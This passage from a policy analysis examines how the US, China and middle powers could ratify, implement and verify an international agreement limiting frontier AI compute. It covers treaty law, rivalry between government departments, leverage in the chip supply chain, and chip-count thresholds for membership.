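A president can instead ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by ordinary legislation, as Richard Nixon did with the first strategic arms agreement in 1972. This takes only a majority in each house, though Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end debate. The fastest way is a political commitment, which needs no vote, but the next president can easily abandon one, as Trump did when he withdrew from the Iran deal. China would have to consider that Trump has only two years left in office.

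A 1961 US law forbids the president to commit the country to limiting its armed forces or armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress. The law was not written with AI in mind, and lawyers could dispute whether it covers an agreement on civilian data centres. It would apply much more clearly to an agreement on military AI.

Even with an approved treaty, inspectors would need a domestic law to enter private buildings. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress took another 18 months to pass a law that set out how officials would get a search warrant when an owner refused entry. The same law lets the president block a challenge inspection on grounds of national security, although the convention does not allow members to refuse one. An AI law with a similar exception would give China grounds to claim the same right.

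Congress can also push a president towards tougher controls. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the H200 approvals, which included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Tencent's allowance was nearly five times the 32,000 chips in the example. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times expects Democrats in the new Congress to press for stricter controls from January.

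The president's departments do not agree with each other either. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* relays a CNN report that the Commerce Department resisted the November rule on rented chips for some time. Treasury Secretary Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Greer pushed for it. Commerce, which has to enforce the rule, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Trump said that one of the two secretaries wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted a "blow-up". According to The Straits Times, Bessent later played down the differences and told CNBC that everyone was committed to the president's instructions.

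A treaty would need even more departments to cooperate. The Commerce Department holds the export records, the Energy Department's laboratories have experience with nuclear verification, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies control the secret data centres that China would most want to see. Any of them could delay an inspection without openly opposing the treaty. Rivals can also exploit divisions within a government. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, told Bloomberg that Beijing needed to negotiate with the friendlier members of Trump's team to stop further controls.

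### Who can say no in Beijing

In China, the standing committee of the National People's Congress formally ratifies important treaties. It is unlikely to reject one that Xi supports, because the Communist Party's leaders settle such questions beforehand. The harder problem is getting several bureaucracies to carry out what the leaders have promised.

The Cyberspace Administration supervises AI services that the public can use. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the chip and telecommunications industries, and the National Development and Reform Commission plans large investments, including data centres. The Ministry of Commerce controls exports, while the Ministry of State Security handles espionage and would probably treat foreign inspectors as a threat. The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, commands the army.

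The officials who have done most of the recent negotiating have no authority over military sites. Days before the September summit, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who usually handles trade, held about eight hours of talks in New York that covered notices of AI incidents, according to The Tribune. It makes sense for these officials to negotiate over incidents at companies. But to agree on limits that also cover militaries, the two countries' leaders would have to overrule their own generals and intelligence officials, so an agreement would depend heavily on the leaders' personal support.

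### What middle powers could do

Middle powers have their strongest leverage in the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds that even a cheap chemical can delay production if it must be exceptionally pure and customers need a long time to approve a new supplier. Japanese companies make many such chemicals. Belfield expects this concentration to last, because the industry took decades and trillions of dollars to build.

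Restrictions on memory show that refusing to sell can work. In December 2024 Samsung shipped an estimated seven million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers. New US export controls then effectively closed the Chinese market. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output of computing power could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. But so far, Washington has used its allies' leverage more than the allies have. The memory makers were following US rules, and bills in the Senate would similarly compel the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026).

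Suppose Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands jointly refused to supply anyone until the United States and China accepted limits. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the world's total AI computing power grows at the same rate, a year without new chips would leave everyone with about 40% of what they would otherwise have had.

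The suppliers' refusal to sell would harm the United States most, because it gets most of the chips, while China would keep its own small production. Washington could retaliate, since ASML's machines contain American parts and the three Asian suppliers depend on American military protection. China could withhold critical minerals such as gallium and germanium. The suppliers would also hurt themselves, because TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are now the three most valuable companies in Asia outside state ownership. These consequences would make the threat hard to believe. The suppliers could more plausibly attach conditions to sales, such as a register of chips or a right to inspect them.

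Their governments have shown little sign of acting together. The middle powers' main joint effort is the September declaration on frontier AI, and Japan and South Korea, two of the countries with the most to withhold, did not sign it at its launch.

Countries without a place in the supply chain can still control access to their customers. A large market such as the EU or India can set conditions for selling AI there, but not for models that developers keep for their own use. India's position also shows why joint action is difficult. It belongs to Pax Silica, a US-led group on technology and supply chains, but has stayed out of WAICO and did not sign the September declaration. It has long argued that AI rules must not lock in the gap between rich and poor countries, and a ban on new frontier developers might do that.

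### A few members or nearly all

A small group of countries would be enough if training a dangerous model still took about 32,000 recent chips. The group would have to include the United States and China, which have most of the chips, and secure cooperation from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Together they could track new chips from the factory and look for large sites in other countries. This would work only if developers could not train efficiently across many small sites and nobody had published a model that was easy to upgrade. The group would also have to account for chips already sold, including smuggled chips, which by the median estimate number about 20 times the 32,000 in this example.

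Scher and colleagues prefer few parties because a small council can act quickly. Their plan would let the council add states with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development", which could include the chip suppliers.

The group would need more members to cover clusters of about 1,200 chips. Such a cluster draws less than two megawatts, and countries that import chips or host data centres could have many of them. Inspectors would need those countries' customs records and permission to enter buildings. Perhaps a few dozen members would be enough if the suppliers refused to sell to non-members.

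If the threshold were about 150 chips, nearly every country would have to take part, since a university or a modest company could own that much hardware. Even universal membership would not be enough, because each government would have to find small clusters on its own territory, and many have nobody trained to look. A government that cannot search would be legally bound if it signed, but there would be little evidence that it was complying. The six layers of checks that Baker and colleagues describe are for much larger projects, with thousands of chips.

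Starting a register of chips early would help track new hardware. If the world's computing power kept growing 2.5 times a year, a register of every chip sold from now on would cover about 94% of it after three years. The unregistered 6% would be all the chips that exist today, less any that had worn out. That stock could supply more than 100,000 clusters of 150 chips each.

Who needs to take part also depends on the agreement's purpose. If the United States and China only want to stop each other from racing ahead, they can worry less about a small cluster that reproduces a three-year-old capability, so a small group of members could be enough for much longer. If the aim is to keep a particular capability, such as designing a biological weapon, away from everyone, more members are needed as training gets cheaper.

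Rapid progress in algorithms also makes a large membership harder to run. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, members would have to lower a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to about 5 × 10²³ within three years to keep the same capability out of reach. Two governments might agree on a sixfold cut every year, but a conference of 190 probably could not. Members could let a small council set the threshold, though countries such as India would then have to enforce limits that others had chosen.
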